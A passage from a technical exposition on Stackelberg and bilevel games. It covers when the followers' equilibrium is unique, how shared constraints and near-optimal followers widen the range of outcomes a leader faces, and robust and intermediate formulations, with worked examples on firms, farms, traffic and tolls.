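This is positive for every nonzero d exactly when a lies strictly between −1 and 1. At a = 1 it is zero when d_1 = d_2, which is the direction of the continuum of equilibria. It does not depend on the subsidy x, so one calculation covers every x the government can choose. In general, the leader has to check the condition for each x.

Suppose g_r is differentiable, and let G be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to y. If G + Gᵀ is positive definite everywhere, the game is diagonally strictly convex. For the two firms with equal weights, (G + Gᵀ)/2 has 1 on the diagonal and −a off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 − a and 1 + a.

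The duopoly example satisfies Rosen's condition with any number of followers. Suppose n firms respond to the leader's output, and the price falls by b for each unit that any firm makes. As long as the price is positive, the expression in Rosen's condition is b times the sum of the squares of the d_i plus b times the square of their sum. This is positive for every n, so the followers have one equilibrium and the leader needs no selection rule.

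### What the weights add

The weights help when one firm influences the other much more strongly than the reverse. Let the first firm's best reply be b·y_2 + x and the second's c·y_1 + x, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Rosen's inequality fails with equal weights, because b + c is above 2, but it holds with weights of 1 on the first firm and 30 on the second. When b and c have the same sign, suitable weights exist exactly when bc is below 1, so one influence can be strong if the other is weak enough.

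If b and c have opposite signs, suitable weights always exist. Take b = 2 and c = −2 with no subsidy, so that one firm wants to do twice what the other does and the other wants to do minus twice what the first does. With equal weights, the cross terms cancel and leave d_1² + d_2², so (0,0) is the only equilibrium. This game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the two costs become exact opposites after adding to each firm's cost a suitable term that depends only on the other firm's decision, which doesn't affect best replies. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives a uniqueness condition for two-player games of this kind that involves only each player's own curvature, so strict convexity in each follower's own decision is enough for uniqueness when two followers have directly opposed interests.

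### Unique equilibria that fail the test

Rosen's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium. At a = 2 and x = 1.5, the condition fails, but the two firms still have a single equilibrium because the upper end of the interval stops them from reinforcing each other further.

Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, discuss a case from communication networks in which two users bid for shares of one unit of capacity. Each user pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it, so user i's cost is b_i − b_i/(b_1 + b_2). In the only equilibrium, each user bids ¼. Altman and colleagues prove that the matrix test fails for every choice of weights.

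The test fails at the point their proof uses, where one user bids nothing. But when both bids are positive, equal weights make the off-diagonal terms cancel and leave a positive diagonal. No equilibrium contains a zero bid, because a user whose rival bids nothing could always win everything with a smaller bid. Rosen's argument only compares equilibria with each other, so it still proves uniqueness when restricted to positive bids. A leader whose followers fail the test should therefore check where it fails before concluding that several equilibria exist.

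This condition can be hard to verify. In quadratic games, G does not depend on y, so checking the condition only requires computing eigenvalues. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for games with polynomial payoffs, deciding whether a game is monotone is strongly NP-hard once some player's payoff has degree 3 or more in that player's own decision. The paper also gives a sequence of increasingly strong tests, each solvable in polynomial time. Each test tries to write a certain polynomial as a sum of squares, which would show that it is never negative. For almost all monotone games, one of the tests succeeds, though later tests require solving larger optimization problems.

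### Potentials and contracting replies

Some games have a potential, a function P(x,y) that changes by the same amount as a follower's cost whenever that follower alone changes its decision. The game has at most one equilibrium if P is strictly convex in all the followers' decisions y jointly, and each follower's feasible set is convex and doesn't depend on the other followers' decisions. At an equilibrium, no follower can lower P alone, and adding up the followers' first-order conditions shows that P does not fall in any feasible direction. By convexity, the equilibrium therefore minimises P, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimiser.

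The two firms have the potential

P(x,y) = ½y_1² + ½y_2² − a·y_1·y_2 − x(y_1 + y_2)

which is strictly convex exactly when a lies strictly between −1 and 1. This agrees with Rosen's condition because the stacked gradient of a potential game is the gradient of P, and a differentiable function is strictly convex exactly when its gradient is strictly monotone. A potential is therefore a convenient way to verify Rosen's condition. It exists only if the followers' mutual influences are symmetric, at least after a rescaling of their costs.

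The followers can have several equilibria even when P has a unique global minimum. At a = 2 and x = ½, P has its only global minimum at (1,1), where it equals −2, but (−1,−1) and (−½,−½) are also equilibria. At (−½,−½), neither firm can lower P by moving alone, but they can lower it by moving together.

Another condition is that the best-reply map, which takes a list y and returns the list of each follower's best reply to it, is a contraction. This means that, for some fixed k below 1, the distance between any two lists after applying the map is at most k times the distance before. An equilibrium is a list that the map leaves unchanged. The map cannot bring two equilibria closer together, so there is at most one. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is also at least one if the followers choose from closed sets. The followers' costs need not be convex or differentiable, as long as each follower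 always has exactly one best reply.

For the two firms the factor is |a|, since moving replies that fall outside the interval to the nearest endpoint never increases the distance between them. The followers can also find the equilibrium by repeatedly replying to each other's choices. At a = ½ and x = ¼, firms that start from 0 and reply simultaneously invest ¼, then 3/8, then 7/16, and approach ½.

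This reasoning fails when the duopoly example is extended to three followers. With the usual numbers and a leader who makes 4 units, each follower makes 1 unit in the unique equilibrium. But if the followers start from 0 and each replies to the others' last output, they all alternate between 2 units and 0 forever.

| Followers' game | Rosen's condition | Strictly convex potential | Contracting best replies |
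|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, a between −1 and 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Two firms, a = 2 | no | no | no |
| Two firms with opposite influences, b = 2 and c = −2 | yes | no | no |
| Three followers in the duopoly | yes | yes | no |

In the last two rows a unique equilibrium exists, but followers who jump straight to their best replies may not reach it. In Rosen's model the players instead adjust gradually, and they converge to the equilibrium from any starting point if the strict condition holds. For example, the two firms with opposite influences spiral in towards (0,0) if each moves steadily down the slope of its own cost.

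### Near the edge of uniqueness

When the equilibrium is unique and no constraint binds, the leader can compute how it responds to x as it would with one follower. The matrix of the follower's second derivatives gives way to the derivatives of the stacked gradient g:

m′(x) = −[∇_y g]⁻¹ ∇_x g

Wang and colleagues derive a version that also allows for binding constraints, provided that its matrix is invertible. Each of the two firms invests 1/(1 − a) more for each unit of subsidy, which is 2 at a = ½ and 10 at a = 0.9.

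A government that believes a is 0.9 will therefore choose a subsidy of 0.1 and expect a cost of −1.99. If a is really 1.2, the equilibrium in which both firms cut investment still exists under that subsidy, and the government's cost may be 2.01. Uniqueness in the model is not reliable when the parameters are close to values where it fails, and a very sensitive response is a sign that they are. A leader can instead check for strong monotonicity, which requires (g(y) − g(z))·(y − z) to be at least μ‖y − z‖² for some positive μ, and make sure that μ is well above zero. For the two firms, μ is 1 − |a|.

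### A shared constraint brings the multiplicity back

In Rosen's uniqueness proof, each follower switches from its strategy in one supposed equilibrium to its strategy in another while the other followers keep theirs. If the followers share a constraint, that switch may violate it. The followers' game is then a generalised Nash equilibrium problem, in which each player's feasible set depends on the others' choices.

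Suppose two farms draw water from a reservoir that holds 1 unit. Farm i takes y_i ≥ 0, the total y_1 + y_2 can't exceed 1, and the costs are

f_i(y) = (y_i − 1)²

Each farm wants a full unit, and the other farm's choice affects it only through the limit. Each farm's best reply is to take whatever the other leaves, so every split of the reservoir with y_1 + y_2 = 1 is an equilibrium. Without the limit, the game would be strongly monotone and (1,1) would be its only equilibrium.

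Two of these splits are (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). The proof would have the first farm move from 0.3 to 0.6 while the second stays at 0.7, which needs 1.3 units of water. Both farms would have to change together to move towards the other split, but an equilibrium only rules out gains from changing alone. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) describes multiple equilibria as usual under shared constraints, even when all the problems are convex.

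As with the firm with two plants, this matters only if the leader's cost depends on the split. For example, a town downstream of the first farm, with cost L = y_1, could face any cost from 0 to 1, depending on which equilibrium the farms play.

A regulator can shrink the range of equilibria by charging for water. At a price x per unit, farm i wants 1 − x/2. If x is below 1, the two farms together want more than the reservoir holds, and the equilibria are the splits in which neither takes more than 1 − x/2. The first farm's share then lies between x/2 and 1 − x/2, an interval of length 1 − x. At a price of 1, each farm wants half, and at higher prices the limit no longer binds. The equilibrium is therefore unique at any price of 1 or more, so a leader who can set the price can remove the ambiguity instead of guessing which equilibrium the farms will reach.

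### Rosen's normalised equilibrium

Rosen proposed a way to single out one equilibrium in games with shared constraints. In the farms' game, the multiplier u_i on the limit is the rate at which farm i's cost would fall if it alone were allowed slightly more water. At a split of the reservoir, u_i = 2(1 − y_i), so the multipliers vary between equilibria. At (0.3, 0.7), they are 1.4 and 0.6. An equilibrium is normalised for given positive weights r_i if r_i·u_i is the same number for every follower. Rosen proved that if the game is diagonally strictly convex with these weights, there is at most one such equilibrium.

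For the farms the condition gives

y_1 = r_1/(r_1 + r_2)

Equal weights select (½, ½), and weights of 3 and 1 select (¾, ¼). Bongarti and Hintermüller show more generally that raising one player's weight shifts the selected equilibrium in that player's favour. They describe the weights as a device for choosing among equilibria. This is fair, because every split in which both farms get some water is normalised for some weights. The theorem guarantees a unique normalised equilibrium only once the weights have been chosen.

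The usual choice is equal weights, and the equilibrium they select is also called a variational equilibrium. One argument for equal weights is that the multipliers can then be read as a price. At (½, ½) both multipliers are 1, and at a price of 1 each farm would buy half the reservoir. If the followers do buy the shared resource at a uniform price, the equal-weight equilibrium is a sensible prediction.

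Without such a market, the selection depends on the units of cost. Multiplying the first farm's cost by 3 changes neither its behaviour nor the set of equilibria, but it moves the equal-weight equilibrium from (½, ½) to (¾, ¼). Treating the original units as the right ones means comparing one follower's losses with another's, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not require.

The selected equilibrium can also be implausible. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives a driving game with three cars in which, under the normalised solution, one car fails to block another, although one would expect it to. According to *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025), the normalised solution is so standard that many works assume it without saying so.

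This habit is risky in a Stackelberg game. A leader who computes the followers' response with a standard solver may get the normalised equilibrium, see one answer for each x, and conclude that selection doesn't matter. The town below the first farm would compute a cost of ½, when the optimistic cost is 0 and the pessimistic cost is 1.

### Road traffic, where only part of the outcome is unique

Followers can also have many equilibria that differ only in ways that don't matter to the leader. Wang and colleagues mention traffic routing as a game with several equilibria. In the standard model, many drivers each choose a route through a network, and the time c_e(v_e) to travel along a link e depends on the number v_e of cars on it. In equilibrium, no driver can find a quicker route. If every link gets slower as it gets busier, all equilibria put the same number of cars on each link.

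The proof follows Rosen's, with links in place of followers. Suppose two equilibria have link flows v and w, with the same drivers making the same journeys. At the travel times that v produces, the drivers in v are already on their quickest routes, so reassigning them to the routes in w would not reduce their total time:

Σ_e c_e(v_e)·v_e ≤ Σ_e c_e(v_e)·w_e

Swapping v and w gives a similar inequality, and adding the two gives

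Σ_e (c_e(v_e) − c_e(w_e))·(v_e − w_e) ≤ 0

Since c_e is strictly increasing, every link on which v and w differ would contribute a positive term. So v = w.

These flows need not determine how many drivers take each route. Suppose 100 drivers go from A to B and then from B to C, and each stage has a northern and a southern road. All four roads are identical, so every equilibrium has 50 cars on each. But the 50 who take the northern road to B may all stay north, all cross to the southern road, or split between the two. The number of drivers who change sides at B can therefore range from 0 to 100.

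If a city wants to reduce total travel time, its optimistic and pessimistic problems are the same, because total travel time depends only on the link flows, which are unique. If it wants to protect cyclists at B from cars changing sides, it faces a selection gap even though every road has strictly increasing travel times. Unique link flows also don't determine which vehicles use each road. If 50 lorries and 50 cars choose between two identical parallel roads, and each vehicle slows traffic equally, each road will carry 50 vehicles, but all the lorries may be on the one that passes a school.

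It also matters that travel times strictly increase with traffic. If two roads have equal travel times that do not depend on traffic, any division of the drivers between them is an equilibrium. The argument also assumes that no single driver can affect travel times. For networks in which each player ships a substantial amount of traffic, Altman and colleagues report that earlier work proved uniqueness under convexity and certain monotonicity assumptions, but that researchers have verified Rosen's condition only in special cases.

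### Several leaders

When several leaders share the same followers and E(x) has one member for every x, the leaders must all expect the same response. Otherwise, optimistic leaders can each count on a different equilibrium, as the two towns did when each expected the hauliers to go to the other. Kulkarni and Shanbhag note that the optimistic and pessimistic versions of such a game coincide when the follower equilibrium is unique, and that the known existence results for equilibria covered only this case before their work.

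Hori, Tsuyuguchi and Fukuda (2024), in *A method for multi-leader—multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function*, assume a unique follower equilibrium, partly because the pessimistic version of the game might otherwise have no solution. The equilibrium is unique because the derivative matrix of the followers' stacked gradient is positive definite for every x, which is Rosen's test with equal weights. Each follower's feasible set is compact and convex and may depend on the leaders' decisions but not on those of the other followers, which excludes shared constraints.

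They can then replace y in each leader's cost with the response y(x), which leaves an ordinary Nash game among the leaders. The response can have kinks where a follower's constraint starts to bind, so they smooth it and solve a sequence of approximations. The limits satisfy the leaders' first-order conditions but need not be equilibria, since a leader's cost may not be convex in its own decision after y(x) is substituted.

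In Pang and Fukushima's example, the follower response is unique and the leaders have no equilibrium. With a unique response, the leaders can also have many equilibria. Suppose two agencies subsidise the two firms, with a = ½ and x = x_1 + x_2, and agency k has cost x_k² − y_1 − y_2. The firms reach full investment when the combined subsidy is ½. Each agency gains by paying more when the total is below ½ and by paying less when it is above. Every division of ½ between the agencies is therefore an equilibrium, and each agency prefers the one in which the other pays all of it.

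Kulkarni and Shanbhag doubt that the assumption fits most applications, because E(x) usually has several members when the followers' problems have constraints. The proof of Rosen's theorem shows that a strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium when the followers' constraints are separate, so the doubt applies mainly to followers who share constraints or strongly influence one another. Electricity markets, one of the main uses of these models, often have shared constraints because generators send power through the same lines.

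## Followers who are only nearly optimal

Players minimise costs until the text switches to payoffs. If the follower has a unique best reply, the leader can predict what a perfect optimiser would do. But real followers often only nearly optimise, and the leader's cost can vary widely among nearly optimal replies. The leader can therefore face a range of outcomes even when the follower's cost is strictly convex, and the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions then lead to different predictions within that range.

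### Replies within a tolerance

Loridan and Morgan used S_ε(x), the set of replies whose cost to the follower is within ε of the minimum, to repair pessimistic problems that have no solution. Here the tolerance describes how followers behave. The selection gap over this set is

G_ε(x) = max { L(x,y) : y in S_ε(x) } − min { L(x,y) : y in S_ε(x) }

Yu (2026) calls this gap the ambiguity premium in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*. Raising the tolerance ε can only add replies, so the gap never shrinks.

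Followers miss their optimum for several reasons. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, give the example of an engineer whose "follower" is a physical system that slows down as it approaches a minimum, so the engineer may stop it early. The survey by Beck and colleagues adds followers who lack an exact method for their problem or the time to run one. A leader may also be able to check only that a reply is approximately optimal, for example because a contract leaves the follower some latitude.

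The same set also accounts for errors in the leader's estimate of f. If that estimate is wrong by at most δ at every reply, the follower's true best reply is at most 2δ worse than optimal in the leader's model, because the error can raise the apparent cost of that reply by up to δ and lower that of another by up to δ.

### The square-root bound

Suppose the follower has a unique best reply m(x), and its cost grows by at least μ times the squared distance from it:

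f(x,y) ≥ f(x,m(x)) + μ‖y − m(x)‖²

Suppose also that the leader's cost is Lipschitz in y with constant K, so that moving the reply by a distance d changes L by at most Kd. If y is in S_ε(x), then μ‖y − m(x)‖² ≤ ε, so y lies within √(ε/μ) of m(x). Any two near-optimal replies are then at most 2√(ε/μ) apart, and

G_ε(x) ≤ 2K√(ε/μ)

With ε = 0.01, μ = 1 and K = 5, the bound is 2 · 5 · 0.1 = 1, which is a hundred times the follower's tolerance. It is exact for f(x,y) = y² and L(x,y) = 5y, where the near-optimal replies run from −0.1 to 0.1 and the leader's cost runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

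In the duopoly, when firm 1 makes 4 units, firm 2's best reply is 2 units, which earns it 4. If firm 2 makes 2.1 units instead, its profit falls by 0.01, to 3.99, but firm 1's profit falls forty times as much, from 8 to 7.6.

The square root appears because a smooth cost is flat at its minimum, so a small error barely raises it. How flat the cost is there matters more than whether the best reply is unique. In each row below, the only best reply is y = x.

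| Follower's cost | Largest error at a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| y − x, with y ≥ x | 0.0001 |
| (y − x)² | 0.01 |
| (y − x)⁴ | 0.1 |

The quartic cost is strictly convex, but it does not satisfy the growth condition for any positive μ, so the bound does not apply. In the first row, a constraint stops the follower while its cost still has a positive slope, and the error is only as large as the tolerance.

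Under the usual definition, a strongly convex cost with constant μ satisfies the growth condition with constant μ/2, so the bound becomes 2K√(2ε/μ). Sinha uses the same step to bound the distance between an approximate reply and the exact one. If the follower has several exact best replies, Yu's version of the bound adds K times the largest distance between any two of them.

Yu points out that a leader can reduce its exposure by choosing a decision at which its own cost changes less with the follower's reply (a smaller K) or one that makes the follower's cost steeper around its minimum (a larger μ). Demanding more precision from the follower lowers the bound slowly, since dividing it by 10 requires a tolerance 100 times smaller.

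### Tolls on two parallel roads

Yu's first case study has a planner who sets tolls x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 2, on two roads that join the same two places. A representative user splits one unit of traffic between them. Apart from the toll, the first road costs 1 and the second 1.2, so the user minimises

f(x,y) = (1 + x_1)y_1 + (1.2 + x_2)y_2

The planner's cost is 1.5y_1² + y_2² for congestion, minus 0.3 times the toll revenue, plus 0.05(x_1² + x_2²) to discourage extreme tolls. The user is indifferent between the roads when x_2 = x_1 − 0.2. Otherwise, the user's unique best reply is to put all the traffic on the cheaper road.

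Yu used a tolerance of 0.1 to evaluate 21 policies that give different weights to the best-case cost and the gap, along with 80 sampled policies. The table shows six of the reported policies, and its last column is the sum of the best-case cost and the gap.

| Tolls | Exact best reply | Best-case cost | Gap | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | any split | 0.382 | 0.864 | 1.246 |
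| 1.6 and 1.2 | all on road 2 | 0.391 | 0.449 | 0.840 |
| 1.6 and 1.0 | all on road 2 | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.878 |
| 2.0 and 0 | all on road 2 | 1.063 | 0.137 | 1.200 |
| 0 and 0 | all on road 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.500 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | all on road 1 | 0.425 | 0.875 | 1.300 |

With no tolls, or with two equal ones, the exact reply is unique, but the gap is slightly larger than at the policy where the user is indifferent. Road 1 is cheaper by only 0.2, so a user with a tolerance of 0.1 may send up to half the traffic down road 2. In general, the largest share that can take the more expensive road is the tolerance divided by the difference in cost. With tolls of 2 and 0, the difference is 1.8, so that share is at most about 0.06.

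However, the gap alone is a poor guide to policy. The policy with the smallest gap has a worst-case cost of 1.2, while tolls of 1.6 and 1.2 guarantee a cost of at most 0.84 and do nearly as well as the optimist's policy in the best case. A planner who wants a guarantee should minimise the worst-case cost, which depends on both the gap and the best-case cost.

The gap also doesn't show whether the planner's cost will be higher or lower than predicted. In all five rows with a unique reply, that reply is the worst one for the planner within the tolerance, because the planner wants the traffic spread out and the exact reply puts it all on one road. If the planner predicts the exact reply, the cost can be lower than expected but never higher. But a planner who assumes that followers will choose whichever split within the tolerance suits the planner may set both tolls to 1 and expect a cost of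 0.425, when the exact reply gives 1.3.

### Planning power plants

In Yu's second case study, the follower's cost is strictly convex, so the gap comes only from near-optimal replies. The leader chooses how many gigawatts of solar, wind, gas and battery capacity to build, and the follower chooses the average output of each. The follower's cost includes a quadratic penalty when a technology's output differs from a fixed fraction of its capacity, and another when total output misses a demand of 5 gigawatts. The leader's cost includes construction, operation and its own quadratic penalties. Total capacity must be at least 5 gigawatts, and no technology may exceed 60 per cent of it.

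The tolerance is 0.5, and costs are in billions of dollars a year.

| Plan | Total capacity (GW) | Best-case cost | Gap | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the lowest best-case cost | 5.00 | 0.599 | 1.129 | 1.728 |
| Search for the smallest gap | 8.31 | 1.132 | 0.370 | 1.502 |
| Three quarters of the way from the first to the second | 7.49 | 0.949 | 0.518 | 1.467 |
| Gas-heavy, set by hand | 5.20 | 0.596 | 0.922 | 1.518 |
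| Renewables-heavy, set by hand | 7.00 | 1.451 | 1.460 | 2.911 |

The larger plan is less exposed mainly because its output is close to demand, where the leader's penalty for missing demand is nearly flat. This flatness makes K smaller, which is the first of Yu's two remedies. As in the toll example, the choice with the smallest gap does not have the lowest worst-case cost.

Yu also tested the square-root rate, using a plan halfway between the two search results. The gap divided by √ε was 0.81 at ε = 0.05, 0.98 at ε = 0.5 and 1.69 at ε = 4. The ratio is fairly steady for small tolerances, as the theory predicts, and rises for large ones because the leader's cost is quadratic, so it gets steeper further from the exact reply.

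The dollar figures deserve little weight. The hand-set gas plan has a lower best-case cost and a smaller gap than the plan from the first search, so that search missed a better solution, as Yu acknowledges. The tolerance is also large, since the follower's minimum cost under the first plan is only about 1.7. Because the model links output to capacity only through a penalty, the follower's exact reply to that plan runs the gas plants at about 3.04 gigawatts when the leader has built 2.58. The study still serves its purpose of showing that a strictly convex follower can leave a wide gap.

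### When the solver's tolerance moves the solution

Numerical solvers accept a point as feasible if it violates the constraints by less than some small tolerance. Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2023), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, built a game in which this harmless-looking practice changes the answer completely. Their players maximise. With the signs reversed, the leader picks x_1 and x_2 from two intervals of positive numbers, and the follower picks a chain y_1, …, y_n and two further numbers u and v. The costs are

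L = −x_1 + 2u − v

f = −y_1 + y_n(x_1 + x_2 − u − v)

and the follower's constraints are y_1 + y_n = ½, y_i² ≤ y_{i+1} along the chain, y_i ≥ 0, 0 ≤ u ≤ x_1 and −x_2 ≤ v ≤ x_2.

If y_n were 0, the chain of inequalities would force every other y_i to be 0 too, and y_1 + y_n could not equal ½. So y_n is positive, and the follower lowers its cost by making u and v as large as possible. Its unique best reply has u = x_1 and v = x_2, so the leader's cost is x_1 − x_2. If both intervals run from 1 to 100, the leader should choose (1, 100), which gives a cost of −99.

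But y_n is tiny, because each link of the chain squares the number before it. With n = 6 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A solver with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can set it to exactly 0, and the follower then appears indifferent between all values of u and v. An optimistic leader assumes u = 0 and v = x_2, chooses (100, 100) and expects −200, but gets 0 from the true reply. A pessimistic leader assumes u = x_1 and v = −x_2, chooses (1, 1) and also gets 0 from the true reply. Both do 99 worse than with the correct decision, and wider intervals make the loss arbitrarily large at the same solver tolerance.

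This follower's problem has only 8 variables and 16 constraints for n = 6, and all the constraint coefficients are 1. Its feasible set is convex and its best reply is unique, but its cost is not convex because it multiplies y_n by u and v. The trouble would arise even without a violated constraint. Choosing the right u and v lowers the follower's cost by less than 10⁻⁷ over these intervals, so a follower who ignored differences of that size could choose any values.

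The paper shows a better guarantee for linear bilevel problems. Under a technical condition on the solver's output, a point that violates the constraints and optimality conditions by ε lies within a constant times ε of an exactly feasible solution. Whether the same holds for convex nonlinear follower problems remained open. A user with a nonconvex follower should check the final reply separately, for instance by re-solving the follower's problem with a much smaller tolerance.

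### Building the tolerance into the leader's problem

The most direct response is to solve the approximate pessimistic problem over S_ε(x). When ε is large enough that S_ε(x) contains every reply, the leader plays maximin, so the tolerance ε sets how far the leader moves from pessimism towards maximin.

Near-optimal replies can also violate the leader's constraints. Besançon and colleagues require those constraints to hold for every reply in S_ε(x), but evaluate the leader's cost at the exact reply that is best for the leader. In their example, the leader minimises x ≥ 0 and needs the follower's reply y to be at least 1 − x/10. The follower maximises y subject to y ≤ 1 + x/10. Its exact reply is therefore unique and equal to 1 + x/10, so x = 0 is feasible and optimal. If the follower may stop 0.1 short, its reply to x = 0 could be 0.9, which violates the leader's constraint. The leader then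 needs 1 + x/10 − 0.1 ≥ 1 − x/10, so its best decision is x = 0.5.

Protecting only the constraints suits a leader who can tolerate a higher cost but not a violation. A leader who also wants a guaranteed limit on the cost can add "the cost is at most t" as a constraint and minimise t. According to the survey by Beck and colleagues, *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) shows that, under suitable assumptions, this kind of protection leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

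The survey also describes models for leaders who know something about why the follower's choices are suboptimal. In the model of Zare, Prokopyev and colleagues, the follower uses a method from a list of exact and heuristic solution methods, and the leader prepares for the worst method or for an average over them. This is more informative than a tolerance if, for example, an attacker is likely to pick targets by a simple greedy rule. But the leader loses the guarantee if the follower's method isn't on the list.

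### A single equilibrium with near-equilibria far away

With several followers, an ε-equilibrium is a list of replies in which no follower could lower its own cost by more than ε by changing its reply alone. Each follower can be close to its best reply while the group is far from its equilibrium. When the two firms choose investment between −1 and 1, with no subsidy and a mutual influence of a = 0.9, their game is strongly monotone and (0,0) is its only equilibrium. But at (1,1), each firm's best reply is 0.9, which would save it only 0.005. By symmetry, (−1,−1) is also a 0.005-equilibrium. With a tolerance of 0.005, the government's cost can therefore be anything from −2 to 2. At a = ½, the same tolerance keeps each firm within 0.2 of the equilibrium.

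*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) accepts solutions in which the followers' joint response is off by at most ε. It also assumes strong monotonicity, but the example with the firms shows that this assumption alone does not keep the range of outcomes narrow.

In the firms' game, the range narrows to a point as ε tends to 0. Li and colleagues give a game in which it does not. Players maximise payoffs from here to the end of the section. The leader chooses a_0 and two followers choose a_1 and a_2, all of them any number from 0 upwards. Both followers receive

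p = a_1a_2 / ((1 + a_1)(1 + a_2))

and the leader receives −a_0² + (4 − 2p)a_0.

If one follower chooses a positive number, the second follower always gains by choosing a larger one, so the second has no best reply. The only equilibrium is (0,0), where p = 0. The leader's best choice is a_0 = 2, for a payoff of 4. Because the equilibrium is unique for every a_0, optimistic and pessimistic leaders agree.

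If both followers choose 99, each receives 0.99² ≈ 0.98. Neither could get more than 0.99 by changing alone, so this is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01. A leader who played 2 then gets about 0.08 instead of 4. The leader's best choice against these replies is about 1, which yields about 1.04. For smaller ε, the followers can each choose (1 − ε)/ε, and the most the leader can guarantee falls to 1 or less in the limit. The followers also have good reason to play this way, since each gets almost 1 instead of 0.

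The unbounded action sets cause the jump. If the followers choose from compact sets and all payoffs are continuous, then for a fixed leader decision, every limit point of ε-equilibria as ε tends to 0 is an exact equilibrium. The leader's worst payoff over the ε-equilibria therefore tends to its worst payoff over E(x), and its best guarantee tends to V_p. In Li and colleagues' game, the near-equilibria go to infinity as ε tends to 0, so they don't converge to an exact equilibrium. If each follower could choose at most 99, then (99,99) would be an exact equilibrium, and a pessimistic leader would expect about 1.04 even if the followers played only exact equilibria.

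Li and colleagues respond by defining the leader's value as the limit of its guarantees as ε tends to 0. They prefer this to the exact definition partly because E(x) can change abruptly with x, so a leader who computes its decision approximately may face very different equilibria. The limit doesn't protect the leader if the followers' tolerance stays fixed, as in the firms' game. In that case, the leader has to choose an ε and optimise against it.

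### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* studies nearly optimal followers in finite games with one follower. The leader commits to a probability distribution over its actions, and the follower may play any action whose payoff is less than ε below its best payoff. The leader maximises its worst payoff over those follower actions.

A solution exists because the follower uses only replies strictly less than ε below its best. Suppose that after the leader's action A, reply 1 is exactly ε worse for the follower than reply 2, and the leader gets 0 from reply 1 and 1 from reply 2. After action B, reply 1 is worse by 1, and the leader gets 0 from either reply. If the follower could also use replies exactly ε below its best, the leader would need to mix in some of B to rule out reply 1. Any smaller positive amount of B would be better, so there would be no best strategy.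 Under the strict definition, reply 1 is already ruled out after A, so the leader plays A.

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ε below the inducibility gap Δ, the leader can secure at least

V_o − ε/Δ

This is the earlier bound on a small concession, with weight ε/Δ on the second commitment. For example, the inspector can allow for a tolerance of 1 in the original payoffs by inspecting with probability 0.11 instead of 0.10, which lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.01. If ε reaches Δ, the leader's guarantee can drop suddenly.

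This loss, which is proportional to ε, is what a leader gives up when it adjusts its commitment to the tolerance. The bound for convex followers, which involves the square root of ε, instead describes the range of outcomes at a fixed decision. The proportional bound does not apply to a leader who keeps the optimistic commitment in a finite game. The article gives a game in which the optimistic and maximin commitments each secure at least ¼ less than the robust one.

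Defining the tolerance action by action excludes some mixed strategies whose average loss is within the tolerance. At an inspection probability of 0.11, the firm's payoff is 1 lower from cheating than from complying, so a tolerance of 0.5 rules out cheating. But a firm that flips a coin between the two loses only 0.5 on average, and the inspector's expected payoff falls from −0.11 to about −4.8. A leader who thinks the follower might err in this way needs an ε larger than the follower's average loss.

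Robustness also makes the leader's problem much harder to solve. Computing the optimistic commitment takes one linear program for each of the follower's n actions, but the robust commitment depends on which set of actions is near-optimal, and there can be about 2ⁿ such sets. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* proves that finding a commitment within 1/(2n) of the robust value is NP-hard. Checking every set is practical when the follower has only a handful of actions. Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods whenever the optimal commitment is mixed, but warn that these methods do not scale. For larger games, the small concession above is a workable substitute if Δ is well above ε, because computing it takes only linear programs and the leader knows in advance the most it can lose.

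## Assumptions between the two extremes, and adding a strictly convex term

From here on, all players minimise costs, and followers choose exactly optimal replies unless the text says otherwise. The optimistic and pessimistic assumptions have the follower always break ties for or against the leader, respectively. A leader who knows something about how the follower breaks ties can instead spread weight across the tied replies. Many modellers add a small strictly convex term to the follower's cost so that only one reply is optimal, but which reply that is depends on the term.

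### Probabilities on the tied replies

In the mid-1990s Lina Mallozzi and Jacqueline Morgan proposed the intermediate Stackelberg problem. If the best replies to x are y_1, …, y_k, and the leader believes that the follower will choose y_j with probability p_j(x), the leader minimises

Σ_j p_j(x)·L(x,y_j)

If S(x) is a continuum, an average over S(x) replaces the sum. This expected cost always lies between L_o(x) and L_p(x), so the intermediate value lies between V_o and V_p.

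In the game with T and B, let p be the probability that the follower replies with Q, which the leader prefers after either action. The leader's expected cost is 3 − p from T and 4 − 3p from B, so the leader should play T if p is below ½ and B if p is above ½. At p = ½, both actions give an expected cost of 2.5. The leader therefore needs only some confidence about which side of ½ p is on, not an exact estimate.

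The leader's decision can also change gradually as the unfavourable reply becomes more likely. In an example that Caruso and colleagues take from Mallozzi and Morgan, both players choose a number from −1 to 1, with L(x,y) = x + y and f(x,y) = |y² − x⁴|. The follower's best replies to x are x² and −x². An optimistic leader expects −x², so it plays −1 and expects L to be −2. A pessimistic leader prepares for x², so it plays −½ and expects L to be −¼. If the leader gives probability q to the unfavourable reply x², the expected value of L is x + (2q − 1)x². The leader then plays −1, like the optimist, as long as q is at most ¾, which means the unfavourable reply is at most three times as likely as the favourable one. As q rises from ¾ to 1, its decision moves smoothly from −1 to −½.

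### One weight for cooperation

A simpler model needs only one number. In the partial cooperation model, also called the strong-weak problem, the leader minimises

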